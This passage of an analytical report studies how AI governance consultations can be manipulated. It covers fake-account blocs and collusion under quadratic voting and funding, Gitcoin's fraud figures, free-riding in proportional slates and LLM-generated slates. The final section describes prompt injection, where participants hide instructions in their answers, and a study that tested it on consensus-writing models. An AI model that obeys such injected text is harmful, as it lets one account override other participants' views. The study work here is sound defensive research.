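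A consultation would also have too little data to set the weights well. To test the weights' reliability, the researchers split each person's ratings in half and estimated the person's responsiveness to quality from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with more than 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Participants in the 2023 Polis exercise cast about 38 votes each, so their weights would have depended largely on chance.

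### A veto for sincere and organized minorities

Notes can fail to appear without any campaign against them, and the result is the same as if an attack had succeeded. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt. One such post received 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none got enough agreement to appear. DiResta attributes this to raters who could not agree on verifiable facts.

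One side can hide a true note by refusing to accept it, which is a serious weakness in a system for factual notes. The same power to block can be worth having when people vote on rules, because a minority that would suffer under a popular rule has good reason to want a veto and doesn't have to prove the majority wrong.

But people can also use this veto strategically. In the common example, 60 of the smaller group's 400 members oppose P. If 121 opposed it, P's score would fall below the threshold of 0.40, although 82% of all participants would still support P. The rule would have protected a substantial minority if all 121 were sincere, but the votes would be the same if 61 of them liked P and were following a lobbying firm's instructions.

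Organizers could make blocking harder by lowering the threshold to 0.30. The firm would then need to recruit 155 of P's supporters in the smaller group instead of 61. But P would also pass even if a majority of that group (214 of 400) sincerely opposed it. Any threshold that makes strategic blocking harder also makes it harder for sincere opponents to block a statement.

A veto also cannot get a minority's own proposal adopted. Patients who want an AI system to explain medical results in a particular way can block rival statements, but they still need other people's support for their own. A company that is happy with the developer's existing rules has an easier task, because those rules stay in force if it blocks the public's proposals.

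## Quadratic voting and funding: collusion and split accounts

Under quadratic voting, a minority such as the patients' association can get its statement adopted without other groups' approval. Its members can put most of their credits on that statement and win if the statement's opponents care less and spend less. A bloc of accounts can do the same for a statement that almost everyone else dislikes.

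### Why the price is quadratic

Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting for yes-or-no decisions in which people buy votes with money. Someone who wants v votes pays v² dollars, and the organizers share the money among the other voters. Each vote costs more than the last, and someone who already has v votes pays roughly 2v dollars for the next one.

Suppose a voter would gain u dollars from winning and thinks each extra vote has a probability p of changing the outcome. An extra vote is then worth pu, so the voter buys votes until the marginal price, 2v for v votes, reaches pu, which happens at pu/2 votes. A person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many. If p is the same for everybody, each side's vote total is proportional to its total stake, and the side with more to gain wins. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), Lalley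 and Weyl showed that only a quadratic price has this property. Their *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) proves that the outcome approaches the ideal as the population grows.

The argument assumes that each person decides alone and counts only their own gain. If ten people with the same interest agree on a plan, each vote one of them buys also benefits the other nine, so together they buy far more votes than they would separately.

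An AI consultation would more likely give everyone the same number of free credits to spread over many statements, which keeps rich participants from buying the result. A participant then does best by giving each statement votes in proportion to how much they care about it. But someone who cares deeply about every statement gets no more votes than someone who hardly cares about any, so the proof for money doesn't carry over directly. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses this version and presents collusion as the main concern. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) reports that participants in an AI governance experiment with a tool called Inclusive.AI found their contributions meaningful, particularly under quadratic voting with equal power. According to the paper, this method helped minority voices.

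### Splitting credits and adding accounts

A person with C credits can buy √C votes on one statement. If they can divide the same credits among n accounts, each account has C/n credits and buys √(C/n) votes. Together the accounts have

n × √(C/n) = √(nC) votes

With 100 credits, one account gets 10 votes and 100 accounts get 100.

Split accounts matter wherever people can buy or transfer voting credits. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines five blockchain organizations whose members vote with tokens. It calculates that under quadratic voting, an attacker could match the honest voters' power at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, with about $74,900 spread over many wallets. The same money in a single wallet would provide less than 0.4% of that power. Under one vote per token, the attacker would need about 4,000 times as much money. These attacks are hypothetical, and more voters might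 turn out if they noticed a real one.

Charging for wallets doesn't restore the protection. If each wallet costs c dollars to open, an attacker gets the most votes per dollar by putting another c dollars' worth of tokens in it. By repeating this with new wallets, the attacker gets 1/(2√c) votes per dollar however much they spend, so the price per vote stays constant instead of rising as it should under quadratic pricing.

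Free credits make extra accounts even more valuable. If every account receives C credits, n accounts can cast n × √C votes on a statement. Ten accounts then have ten times the power of one, as they would in an ordinary vote.

### Blocking P and installing Q

Suppose everyone has 100 credits, as in the common example, and honest participants spread theirs evenly over ten statements. Each spends 10 credits per statement and gets √10, or about 3.2, votes on it. An account in the bloc can spend all 100 credits on one statement and get 10 votes, so it counts as much as about 3.2 honest participants on that statement.

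Statement P has 880 supporters and 120 opponents, for a net total of about 2,400 votes. The fifty accounts can cast 500 votes against it, so P still passes. Reversing the result would take 241 accounts, compared with just over 760 under a simple majority.

That protection weakens as the list gets longer. If honest participants spread their credits over m statements, a concentrated account counts as much as √m of them:

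| Statements on the list | Honest votes per person on each | Accounts to block P | Accounts to install Q if all opponents vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 241 | 285 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 77 | 91 |
| 275 | 0.60 | 46 | 55 |

With 275 statements, as in the 2023 Polis exercise, the fifty accounts could block P and nearly install Q. If the platform allowed only whole votes, nobody could vote on more than 100 of the statements. If honest participants each chose 100 at random, P would get so few of their votes that 28 accounts could block it. An attacker can therefore gain influence just by submitting more statements.

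Getting Q adopted is much easier if its opponents ignore it. They may think a statement with 5% support has no chance and save their credits for others. The fifty accounts then cast 500 votes for Q, its 50 honest supporters add about 158, and nobody votes against it. If the organizers adopt every statement with a positive total, Q is adopted. If they adopt only the highest-ranked statements, Q still has to outrank others, and its total of about 658 votes is far below P's.

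Q's opponents would each need very few credits to stop it, because the first vote on a statement takes only one. Q would lose if 659 of the 950 opponents spent one credit each, but they would have to know about the threat. Hiding the running totals helps to protect popular statements, but it would also keep everyone else from noticing that Q is ahead. If the totals are visible, the bloc can wait until the last minute to vote.

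A bloc can also attack several statements without losing much power on each. If the fifty accounts split their credits evenly between two statements, they cast about 354 votes on each, 71% of what they could cast on one.

### Trading votes

Real people can gain much of this power without creating extra accounts. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different statements. If they vote separately, each gives their favourite statement 10 votes. If they each agree to split their credits evenly between the two statements, each statement gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this trade in a funding programme run by the blockchain project Optimism. Voters there could not split their tokens among many wallets, but any two of them could still increase their power by a factor of √2.

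When n people each have a different favourite statement, trading multiplies each statement's votes by √n, the same gain as from splitting one person's credits over n accounts. Fifty people who traded this way could give each of their fifty statements about 71 votes instead of 10. Identity checks wouldn't stop them, because all fifty are real people.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl extended the idea from votes to money in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). Under quadratic funding, people donate to projects and a sponsor adds a subsidy. If person i gives cᵢ dollars, the project receives

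F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and no subsidy. If a hundred people give $1 each, it receives (100 × 1)², or $10,000, because broad support suggests that the project benefits many people.

Fake accounts imitate that support. If one donor splits a contribution c equally over n accounts, the project receives (n × √(c/n))² = nc, which is n times what it would receive without the split. The donor in the first example could turn $100 into $10,000 by using a hundred accounts. The sponsor usually has a fixed pool of money, so subsidies for a project with fake donors reduce the subsidies for other projects.

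Project owners can also donate to each other's projects. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two people who each divide c dollars between their own project and the other's. Each project then receives 2c instead of c. In larger groups, the arrangement can remain profitable even if some members break their promise to donate to the others.

### Fake donors at Gitcoin

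Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding for years and has published its own fraud figures. According to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, Gitcoin distributed $38,000 in its first round in 2019 and $4.4 million in its fifteenth.

To limit fake accounts, Gitcoin let donors earn a "Trust Bonus" by linking accounts from services such as Google and GitHub. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* explains that this raised the weight of a donation in the matching formula from 50% to as much as 150%. Gitcoin also used a machine-learning model and simpler rules to look for suspicious accounts, and human evaluators checked random samples to train the model and estimate its errors. Bernardineli (2021) reports in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* that the most useful clues were clusters of accounts at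 the same internet address and the dates when donors created their GitHub accounts. Gitcoin kept flagged accounts from affecting the matching funds.

The flagged shares below come from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*, and the estimates based on human evaluations come from the brief on round 14:

| Round | Donors | Flagged as fake | Estimated to be fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
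| 12 | 27,260 | 29.7% | 16.4% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 35.9% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 39,758 | 23.1% | not given |

The two measures differ because Gitcoin missed some fake accounts and flagged some honest ones. In round 14, it flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 were fake. Even if it caught every fake account, more than 6,000 of the flags were mistakes, and about one in six honest donors lost their influence over the matching funds. Gitcoin attributed the excess flags partly to a cut in human evaluations, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000. The estimates depend on the evaluators' judgment, because nobody knew for certain which accounts were fake.

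At round 14's estimated rate, about 284 fake accounts would join 1,000 honest participants. They could block P under quadratic voting with ten statements, but only if they all worked together. The fake accounts at Gitcoin did not all work together. A large portion belonged to "airdrop farmers", who donated through several accounts in the hope that projects would later give free tokens to their donors. Gitcoin points out that these accounts distorted the matching funds whatever their owners intended. A consultation that pays its participants could also attract people who create extra accounts for the money and don't care about the result.

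Other accounts did appear to serve particular projects. In round 15, Gitcoin investigated a ring of 33 grants that stood to receive about $250,000 in matching funds. After it discounted the flagged accounts, 26 grants lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000 each. This fits Gitcoin's view that a few bad actors were taking money from many projects.

Attackers kept changing their methods, and Gitcoin replaced its detection model in round 15. Gitcoin also concluded that the "stamps" in its identity credential, Gitcoin Passport, which show that the holder has various other accounts, could not serve as a defence on their own. According to Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis*, 58% of the users flagged in that round held a Passport, though some may have been honest people whom the software flagged by mistake.

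The brief on round 14 also describes how strict checks can exclude real participants. Its example is a game with 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. If the organizers demand extensive verification, perhaps only 20 accounts pass in full and 20 in part, and the other 60 are shut out or never try. If the organizers instead admit everyone and flag 15 accounts, two of them wrongly, seven fakes remain but 85 accounts still count. People who worked on detection wrote the brief, so they had a reason to prefer that approach. They also chose the numbers, and round 14's error rate was much worse than two in fifteen.

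By October 2024, Gitcoin's *Sybil Resistance in Quadratic Funding* (2024) listed stamps for social media accounts, transaction histories and biometric checks. Gitcoin had also changed the formula to give less weight to donors who funded the same projects.

### How many colluders it takes

Weyl has argued that quadratic voting can withstand a fair amount of collusion, but a very small group could still do serious damage if nobody expected it. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) used California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage as an example and calculated that three to seven of the most determined opponents could be enough, even in a state that large.

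Two things might hinder such a group. Each member is tempted to buy fewer votes than promised and let the others pay, so the group would need nearly 100 people. If the public expects a conspiracy, people expect a closer result and buy more votes themselves, so the group would need about a thousand. One person voting under several identities would need one to two dozen of them if nobody expects the fraud, but hundreds of thousands if people do. Weyl thinks the authorities would notice an operation of that size.

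The analysis is less reassuring for an AI consultation. Weyl, who helped invent the system, says the results rest on approximations, not full proofs. They also depend on people paying for votes with money. When credits are free and have no other use, a bloc member who breaks a promise saves only credits for other statements. Honest participants who suspect an attack can add votes only by moving credits from other statements they care about. Free credits do prevent the attack by three to seven people, however, because that attack requires them to spend enormous sums.

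### Limiting what each pair can gain

Buterin and colleagues warned in 2018 that collusion and fraud were the main weaknesses of quadratic funding. They suggested identity checks, audits of small groups that received large sums, and heavy penalties. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin then proposed a formula that limits the damage without requiring proof of wrongdoing.

It starts from the fact that the ordinary subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. If donors i and j give cᵢ and cⱼ to the same project, the pair adds 2 × √(cᵢcⱼ) to the subsidy. Buterin multiplies this amount by

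M / (M + T)

where M is a sum the organizers choose, and T measures how much the two donors have given to the same projects. T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects in the round. The more two donors overlap, the smaller the subsidy for each project they share. No pair can bring in more than 2M in total, so k colluders can extract at most k(k − 1)M.

This works very well against a few accounts that spend a lot. If M is $10 and two accounts give $10,000 each to a fake project, the subsidy falls from $20,000 to just under $20. It works much less well against many accounts that each spend a little. Fifty accounts giving $10 each would attract $24,500 under the ordinary formula and still attract $12,250 under this one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts, so the formula still needs some limit on how many accounts one person can open.

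Fifty neighbours who honestly gave $10 each to a playground would lose the same half of their subsidy. If they also gave the same amounts to four other local projects, each pair's contributions would overlap five times as much. The five projects together would then receive only two-thirds more subsidy than the playground alone, compared with five times as much under the ordinary formula.

A commenter on Buterin's proposal raised this problem, citing people who support every environmental project. Buterin conceded that the formula penalizes strong, genuine preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does, but replied that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have other ways to cooperate, such as social pressure or local taxes. This is reasonable for a playground, which the neighbours could pay for themselves, but less convincing for votes on AI rules, because the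 patients' association can't adopt a rule for a company's model, however well its members cooperate.

### Discounts for groups that agree

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that discounting pairs fails their technical test of resistance to collusion. They argue that "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination look the same mathematically, so a formula should reward support from different groups whether or not anyone is cheating.

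Gitcoin adopted a version of this approach, called connection-oriented quadratic funding, in late 2023. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains how it works. For each pair of groups, the software adds up the project's donations from people who are in the first group but not the second, and then from people who are in the second but not the first. It multiplies the two totals and adds the square root of the result to the project's subsidy. A project gets no subsidy if all its supporters belong to the same group and to no other.

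Gitcoin had difficulty choosing the groups. It first looked at public blockchain records of the events donors had attended and the organizations they belonged to, but only around 20% of donors had any. Next, it tried grouping donors only if they had given to exactly the same set of projects. Fake accounts could avoid being grouped if they all donated to one target and each made small donations to a different set of other projects, just as accounts on Community Notes can build up different rating records. Gitcoin then treated each project's donors as a group, so most donors belonged to several groups. An earlier version of the formula also discounted donors with indirect connections, but almost everyone had such connections, so every project received nearly the same amount.

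Of the 38 rounds since the final version was introduced, 32 used it alone or blended with the old formula, and those 32 gave away about $4 million. All eight volunteer round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought the new formula distributed money better. However, one of the researchers had worked part-time at Gitcoin, and the study didn't measure how many fake accounts the new formula stopped. One manager said the formula penalized donors who had independently reached the same conclusion after watching projects deliver results. Half the managers worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

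Miller and colleagues also apply the formula to voting. If each participant belongs to exactly one group, a statement's votes are the sum of the square roots of the groups' total credits. Ten people in one group who each spend 100 credits get √1,000 votes, or about 32, instead of 100. Splitting a fixed number of credits among accounts in the same group adds no votes.

Applying this separately to votes for and against each statement gives the following results for the common example, with ten statements and the 600 and the 400 as the two honest groups:

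| Rule and position of the bloc | Accounts to block P | Accounts to install Q if all opponents vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic voting | 241 | 285 |
| With discount, bloc in the smaller group | 110 | 142 |
| With discount, bloc in its own group | 69 | 112 |
| With discount, bloc in three groups of its own | 23 | 38 |

In this example, the discount makes the attack easier because it reduces the honest majority's votes much more than the bloc's. It treats hundreds of people who agree as one large group. If the bloc can pass as three separate communities, fifty accounts are enough to block P or install Q, even if every opponent votes.

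The discount therefore penalizes real communities that agree, and the largest ones lose the most. Small communities can gain from it. The patients' association might have more influence than under ordinary quadratic voting, but only if the organizers recognized it as a group and kept others from inventing groups. If software infers the groups from how people vote, it will probably count fifty patients who vote alike because they share an illness as one group, but it could count fifty fake accounts with carefully varied votes as several.

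## Proportional slates of statements

Gitcoin's discount works only if somebody first sorts participants into groups. Proportional rules don't need this sorting. They treat any set of participants who approve the same statement as a group, and a large enough group has a claim to a place on the slate. This helps both the patients' association and a bloc of accounts, as quadratic voting does.

Nearly all the work on choosing representative sets of statements is academic, according to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026). The evidence therefore consists of theorems, simulations and small trials, with no record of real attacks.

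### From approval votes to places

Each participant casts an approval ballot, which lists the statements they find acceptable. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues pointed out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) that choosing statements from such ballots is the same problem as electing a committee, so the theory of committee elections applies.

The obvious method, approval voting, fills the k places with the k most approved statements. This can shut out a large minority. If 51% of participants approve one set of statements and 49% approve another, the first set can fill every place.

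A proportional rule instead uses a quota. With n participants and k places on the slate, a group needs n/k members to claim one place. The basic requirement, called justified representation, is that if at least n/k participants all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the slate.

This is a weak promise. Suppose a slate has three places, two thirds of participants approve statements A and B, and the other third approve C and D. A slate of A, C and D passes the test, although it gives the smaller group two places out of three. Two stronger requirements rule this out. Both apply to any group with at least ℓ quotas of members who agree on at least ℓ statements:

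- Proportional justified representation requires at least ℓ statements on the slate that somebody in the group approves.
- Extended justified representation requires that at least one member approve ℓ statements on the slate.

The extended form implies the proportional form, which implies the basic one. All three protect groups rather than particular statements, so a slate can leave P out and still meet every requirement if it includes plenty of other statements that P's supporters like.

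### Two rules on five ballots

Suppose there are five voters and three places. Three voters approve A, B and C, and the other two approve A, B and D.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives a slate 1 point for the first statement on it that a voter approves, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. It selects the slate with the most points across all voters. A voter who approves three statements on the slate contributes 1.83 points, and one who approves two contributes 1.5.

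| Slate | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5.50 | 3.00 | 8.50 |
| A, B, D | 4.50 | 3.67 | 8.17 |
| A, C, D | 4.50 | 3.00 | 7.50 |
| B, C, D | 4.50 | 3.00 | 7.50 |

PAV therefore selects A, B and C. The falling points make it proportional, because a statement gains little from voters who already have many statements they like.

In the method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, voters buy statements together. Each voter gets k credits and each statement costs n, which here means 3 credits per voter and 5 per statement. A statement's supporters split its price equally, except that anyone who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left and the others cover the rest. At each step, the rule buys the affordable statement with the smallest largest individual payment.

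All five voters pay 1 credit each for A and then 1 each for B, which leaves them with 1 credit each. C's supporters now have 3 credits between them and D's have 2, so neither group can afford its statement and the third place stays empty. One common way to fill it is to raise everybody's credits slightly and start again, repeating this until the slate is full. At 3⅔ credits each, C's supporters can pay, and the slate is again A, B and C.

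Both rules satisfy extended justified representation. PAV is hard to compute exactly for long lists, though good approximations exist. Equal shares is quick to compute and easier to explain to participants.

### What fifty accounts can claim

The quota tells us how many accounts a bloc needs. If b accounts join n honest participants, the quota becomes (n + b)/k. To be sure of m places, the bloc needs at least m quotas:

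b ≥ m(n + b)/k, which gives b ≥ mn/(k − m)

For a single place, the guarantee follows from basic justified representation. If a quota of accounts approve only Q, the slate must include Q, because no other statement could represent them. For several places, the guarantee follows from the proportional form of the requirement. If the accounts all approve the same m statements and no others, a rule that satisfies this form must select all m.

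In the common example, 1,000 honest participants and fifty accounts choose 75 principles, so the quota is 1,050/75, or 14. The fifty accounts make up three full quotas and part of a fourth, so they can guarantee the selection of Q and two other principles of their choice, even if every honest participant dislikes all three. If only ten principles were chosen, the quota would be 105 and the fifty accounts couldn't guarantee any.

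| Places on the slate | Quota with 50 accounts | Places the 50 can be sure of | Accounts for one place | Accounts for three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210 | 0 | 250 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 105 | 0 | 112 | 429 |
| 25 | 42 | 1 | 42 | 137 |
| 75 | 14 | 3 | 14 | 42 |

Installing Q takes only 14 accounts, compared with about 5,300 under group-aware consensus. But the bloc gets only its share of the places. Fifty accounts, 4.8% of the participants, get three of the 75 places (4%), whereas under quadratic voting with a long list they could block P and nearly install Q. Whether three places matter depends on the content of the statements, but the "least scary" principle from 2023 suggests that even one can matter.

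A bloc can sometimes do a little better than the guarantee. Under PAV with ten places, just over 100 accounts would win a place if the honest participants all approved the same ten statements. Under equal shares with 75 places, each account has 75 credits and a statement costs 1,050, so the fifty accounts can pay for three statements and have 600 left. If Q's 50 honest supporters still had credits when the rule reached Q, they would pay half its price and the bloc could afford a fourth statement.

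Thin voting gives the bloc little extra advantage here, although it makes attacks much easier in Polis. Under PAV, each honest participant who approved at least one statement on the slate contributes the same total credit to the slate's statements, whether they voted on 38 statements or all 275. If the popular statements are about equally popular, the fifty accounts still get three places.

### Why the bloc can't vote P down

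Voters can't vote against a statement on an approval ballot. Under equal shares, P's 880 supporters would each spend about 1.2 credits on it, and nobody could spend credits to stop them.

The bloc's three statements still displace the three weakest others, and P could be among them. How safe P is depends on how cohesive its supporters are. P's 880 supporters make up 62 full quotas, so if they all approved the same 62 statements, including P, and no others, all 62 would have to be on the slate. If they approved only P, the bloc would need more than 65,000 accounts to remove P's guarantee.

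In practice, each of P's supporters approves a different mixture of statements, and the slate may represent them well without P. If so, P competes with the other popular statements for the remaining places, and the bloc can help those statements by approving them. But this uses up some of the bloc's own claim, because its accounts then count as partly represented.

### Coverage

Some researchers want a slate to represent as many people as possible at least once, rather than give groups places in proportion to their size. A coverage rule scores a slate by the number of participants who approve at least one statement on it. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* presents algorithms for this purpose and tests them on Polis data.

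Coverage is good for isolated minorities, but a bloc can abuse it badly. Suppose the slate has ten places and there are many statements like P, each with 88% support, and opposing one makes a participant no more or less likely to oppose another. Three of these statements cover all but about two of the 1,000 honest participants. A fourth would add almost nobody, while a statement approved by seven accounts that approve nothing else would add seven. If 49 of the bloc's accounts split into seven teams of seven, each approving only its own statement, they could take all seven remaining places. A proportional rule with ten places would not guarantee them any.

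The bloc might not get all seven places, because honest minorities with nothing on the slate would compete for them. But in the Polis data, 56.3% of votes were approvals. The researchers chose not to extrapolate missing votes, partly because doing so would have made it trivial to cover nearly everyone. When a few popular statements satisfy almost everyone, very small teams can decide the rest of the slate.

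### Leaving popular statements off the ballot

Real voters can also manipulate a proportional rule, usually by pretending to be less well represented than they are. In the five-voter example, one of the two voters who like D can approve only D, omitting A and B. The slate A, B, C then gets 7.00 points and A, B, D gets 7.33, so PAV selects D instead of C. A and B still win because the other four voters approve them, so this voter gets all three statements. Equal shares also switches from C to D if organizers fill the empty place by raising everyone's credits.

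This is called free-riding. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that no proportional rule can prevent it completely. The theorem considers rules that always return one definite slate, and it shows that none of them can meet all three of these conditions:

- If at least n/k voters approve one statement and nothing else, and nobody else approves that statement, it gets a place.
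- No voter can gain an additional approved statement, while keeping those they already had, by leaving approved statements off their ballot.
- The slate never includes a statement that nobody approves.

The conditions are deliberately weak. A rule could meet the first while failing every stronger test of proportionality, and the second rules out only one simple kind of lie. Peters translated the conditions into logical formulas, used a computer to check that no rule satisfied them all in a small case, and then extended the result to larger cases by hand. Readers later found a gap in the published proof, and Peters added the third condition to close it.

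The first condition also matters for fake accounts, because it describes a bloc whose members all approve one statement that nobody else likes. Even the weakest form of proportionality in the theorem therefore gives the statement backed by 14 such accounts a place on a slate of 75.

Approval voting avoids free-riding, because withholding approval from one statement can't add votes to another. It is strategyproof if voters care only about how many of the statements they like are selected. A voter with a favourite may still want to withhold approval from its rivals, for example when two statements the voter likes are competing for the last place. Approval voting is also not proportional, so choosing it would mean giving up the protection for minorities.

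Free-riding can make a large difference to a small group. Suppose the patients' association has 50 members who join 1,000 other participants, and the slate has 75 places. The members approve about 88% of the popular statements, as everyone else does, plus three statements about medical advice that nobody else approves. If they vote honestly, each member already approves about 66 statements on the slate. Adding one of the medical statements would therefore raise the PAV total by only 50 × 1/67, or about 0.75 points, while a typical popular statement would add about 14, so none of the three gets a place.

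If the patients approve only the medical statements, those are worth 50, 25 and about 17 points, and all three get places. They displace three popular statements, most of which the patients probably liked, so the patients benefit only if they care more about the medical ones. None of the medical statements would have got a place with honest ballots, which gives real minorities a strong reason to copy the voting pattern of a bloc.

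### How risky free-riding is

A voter who leaves out a popular statement is betting that enough others will approve it. If all five voters in the earlier example did this, three would approve only C and two only D. PAV would select C and D, and no votes would support A or B for the third place. Only one of the two could fill it, so the three voters who like C would get two statements they like instead of three.

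Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, studied a related problem in which a group picks one option on each of several issues. They found that free-riding can succeed under every rule in two large families except the one that picks the most approved option on each issue.

Free-riding can also backfire. If a rule settles the issues one after another, a free-rider who gains influence over the next issue may change its outcome in a way that hurts them later. Predicting whether free-riding will help is computationally hard and requires knowing everyone's preferences on all the issues. In the researchers' simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was still significant. Lackner and colleagues conclude that free-riding is less tempting than one might expect.

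These results carry over only loosely to a slate, where all the statements compete for the same places. They also concern individual voters who care about every issue. A bloc of fake accounts has no sincere preferences about the popular statements, so it loses nothing by leaving them off its ballots. A patients' group also risks little, since a statement with 880 supporters hardly needs another 50. The risk is greater when many groups do this at once, or when the popular statements have barely enough support to win a place.

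Participants may not need to lie to submit a ballot that looks like a free-rider's. In a long consultation, someone can vote on the few statements they care about and leave, and the organizers may count the missing votes as disapproval.

### Choosing a slate from incomplete votes

Halpern and colleagues asked whether a proportional slate is possible when each participant votes on only a small part of the list. Approval totals for each statement aren't enough to identify one. Suppose a slate has two places and there are three statements, A, B and C. Half the participants approve only A, and the other half approve both B and C. Any fair slate has to include A, but all three statements have 50% approval, so organizers can't single out A from the totals. They can do so only by showing at least two of the three statements to the same people and checking which ones they approve together.

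Longer slates require much larger combinations. The researchers proved that if organizers fix in advance which statements each participant will see, the number of participants they need can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. In this worst case, even a few dozen statements would require more participants than anyone could recruit.

Their algorithm therefore uses earlier votes to decide what later participants see. It starts with a provisional slate and shows it to new participants together with some other statements. When the votes suggest that swapping one statement for another would raise the slate's PAV score, the algorithm makes the swap and continues.

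A finished slate is also easy to check if the organizers have complete votes. If a quota of people who all approve some statement approved nothing on the slate, adding that statement would raise the PAV total by at least n/k points, since each of them would contribute a full point. Halpern and colleagues proved that if no single addition would raise the total by that much, the slate satisfies extended justified representation. A slate that fails this check may still be proportional.

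The researchers tested the method on 13 Polis datasets, using software to predict the missing votes. The slates had five, seven or ten statements, and each simulated participant cast 20 votes. Approval voting, which used all the votes, produced slates that passed the check in 62% of cases. The best version of the adaptive method passed in 83%, although it used only a fraction of the votes.

Before the test, Halpern and colleagues removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved. Most of the datasets contained a few statements that almost everybody liked, and including those on the slate made proportionality trivial to achieve. The 2023 Anthropic exercise had many such statements. In such a consultation, a proportional rule may do little for honest minorities, because the popular statements already count as representing them, while still giving a disciplined bloc its three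 places.

The adaptive method also lets a bloc that votes early influence which statements later participants see, which a fixed assignment would not. The bloc can make its own statement look promising and a rival statement look weak. Early passes can similarly make Polis show a new statement less often. The adaptive method's guarantees assume that each new voter is drawn at random from the population. Organizers can come close to this by recruiting a sample and inviting people in random order, but an open link can't ensure it.

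### Slates written by a language model

In the methods described so far, every statement on the slate came from a participant or an organizer. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the statements, using what participants said in their own words. The model predicts how a given participant would rate a given statement and writes new statements meant to appeal to a given set of participants.

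The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement that a quota-sized group of the remaining participants would rate highest, counting only the rating of the group's least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the group, and repeats the search with everyone else.

Fish and colleagues proved that if the model did both jobs perfectly, the result would satisfy a requirement they call balanced justified representation. Each participant is assigned to one statement, with about n/k participants per statement. The requirement is met if no group of at least n/k participants would all rate some other statement higher than any of them rates their assigned one.

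This requirement suits the patients better than PAV does, because it uses ratings and not just approvals. If the patients rate the popular statements "mostly" right and the medical ones "perfectly" right, they have a claim to the medical ones without hiding what else they like. They could still gain by exaggerating their ratings, and so could a bloc.

The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those on a list. A bloc therefore wouldn't have to submit Q, get it past the moderators or wait for the right moment. If a quota of accounts described the same wish in their answers, an ideal model would write the statement for them.

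### The chatbot study

Fish and colleagues tried the procedure in November 2023 as part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme. They recruited 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, through the survey platform Prolific and asked them how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Participants answered four open questions and rated six example statements. GPT-4 then produced a slate of five rules, each with a reason and an example.

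To test the slate, the researchers asked another 100 people how well each statement captured their full opinion. They then matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the total rating. Seventy-five people said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody preferred another statement to the one they were matched with.

This impressive result partly reflects how much people agreed. Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about not giving false information. The overlap has some basis in the answers, since 72 of the original 100 participants raised privacy or control unprompted. However, bland statements can also score well. One of the six examples, which GPT-4 had written before seeing any answers, was that users should always be able to opt out of personalization, and 49 of those 100 participants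 rated it "perfectly". We therefore learn little from the study about how the method would handle a sharp disagreement, or a group that wanted something most people opposed.

With 100 participants and five statements to select, the quota was 20. A group inside the sample would have needed 20 members to claim one statement, and an attacker adding accounts from outside would have needed 25. The way participants were recruited made both very unlikely.

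A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), presents a version called PROSE that uses GPT-4o and needs only the length of the slate and some text about each participant. It can therefore be used with ordinary comments, where nobody has rated any examples, but its predictions depend entirely on how the model interprets the text.

### Instructions hidden in participants' answers

When a language model reads the answers, a participant can attempt a prompt injection attack by submitting instructions instead of an opinion, hoping the model will follow them rather than its original task. The quota does not protect against this, and a successful injection could let one account influence the entire slate.

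In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on models that write a single consensus statement for a group. Their data came from a British experiment in which groups of about five people wrote short opinions on policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. For 62 questions, they replaced one person's opinion with a hostile text and had a model rewrite the statement. They then checked whether the new statement still supported the proposal, opposed it or was ambiguous.

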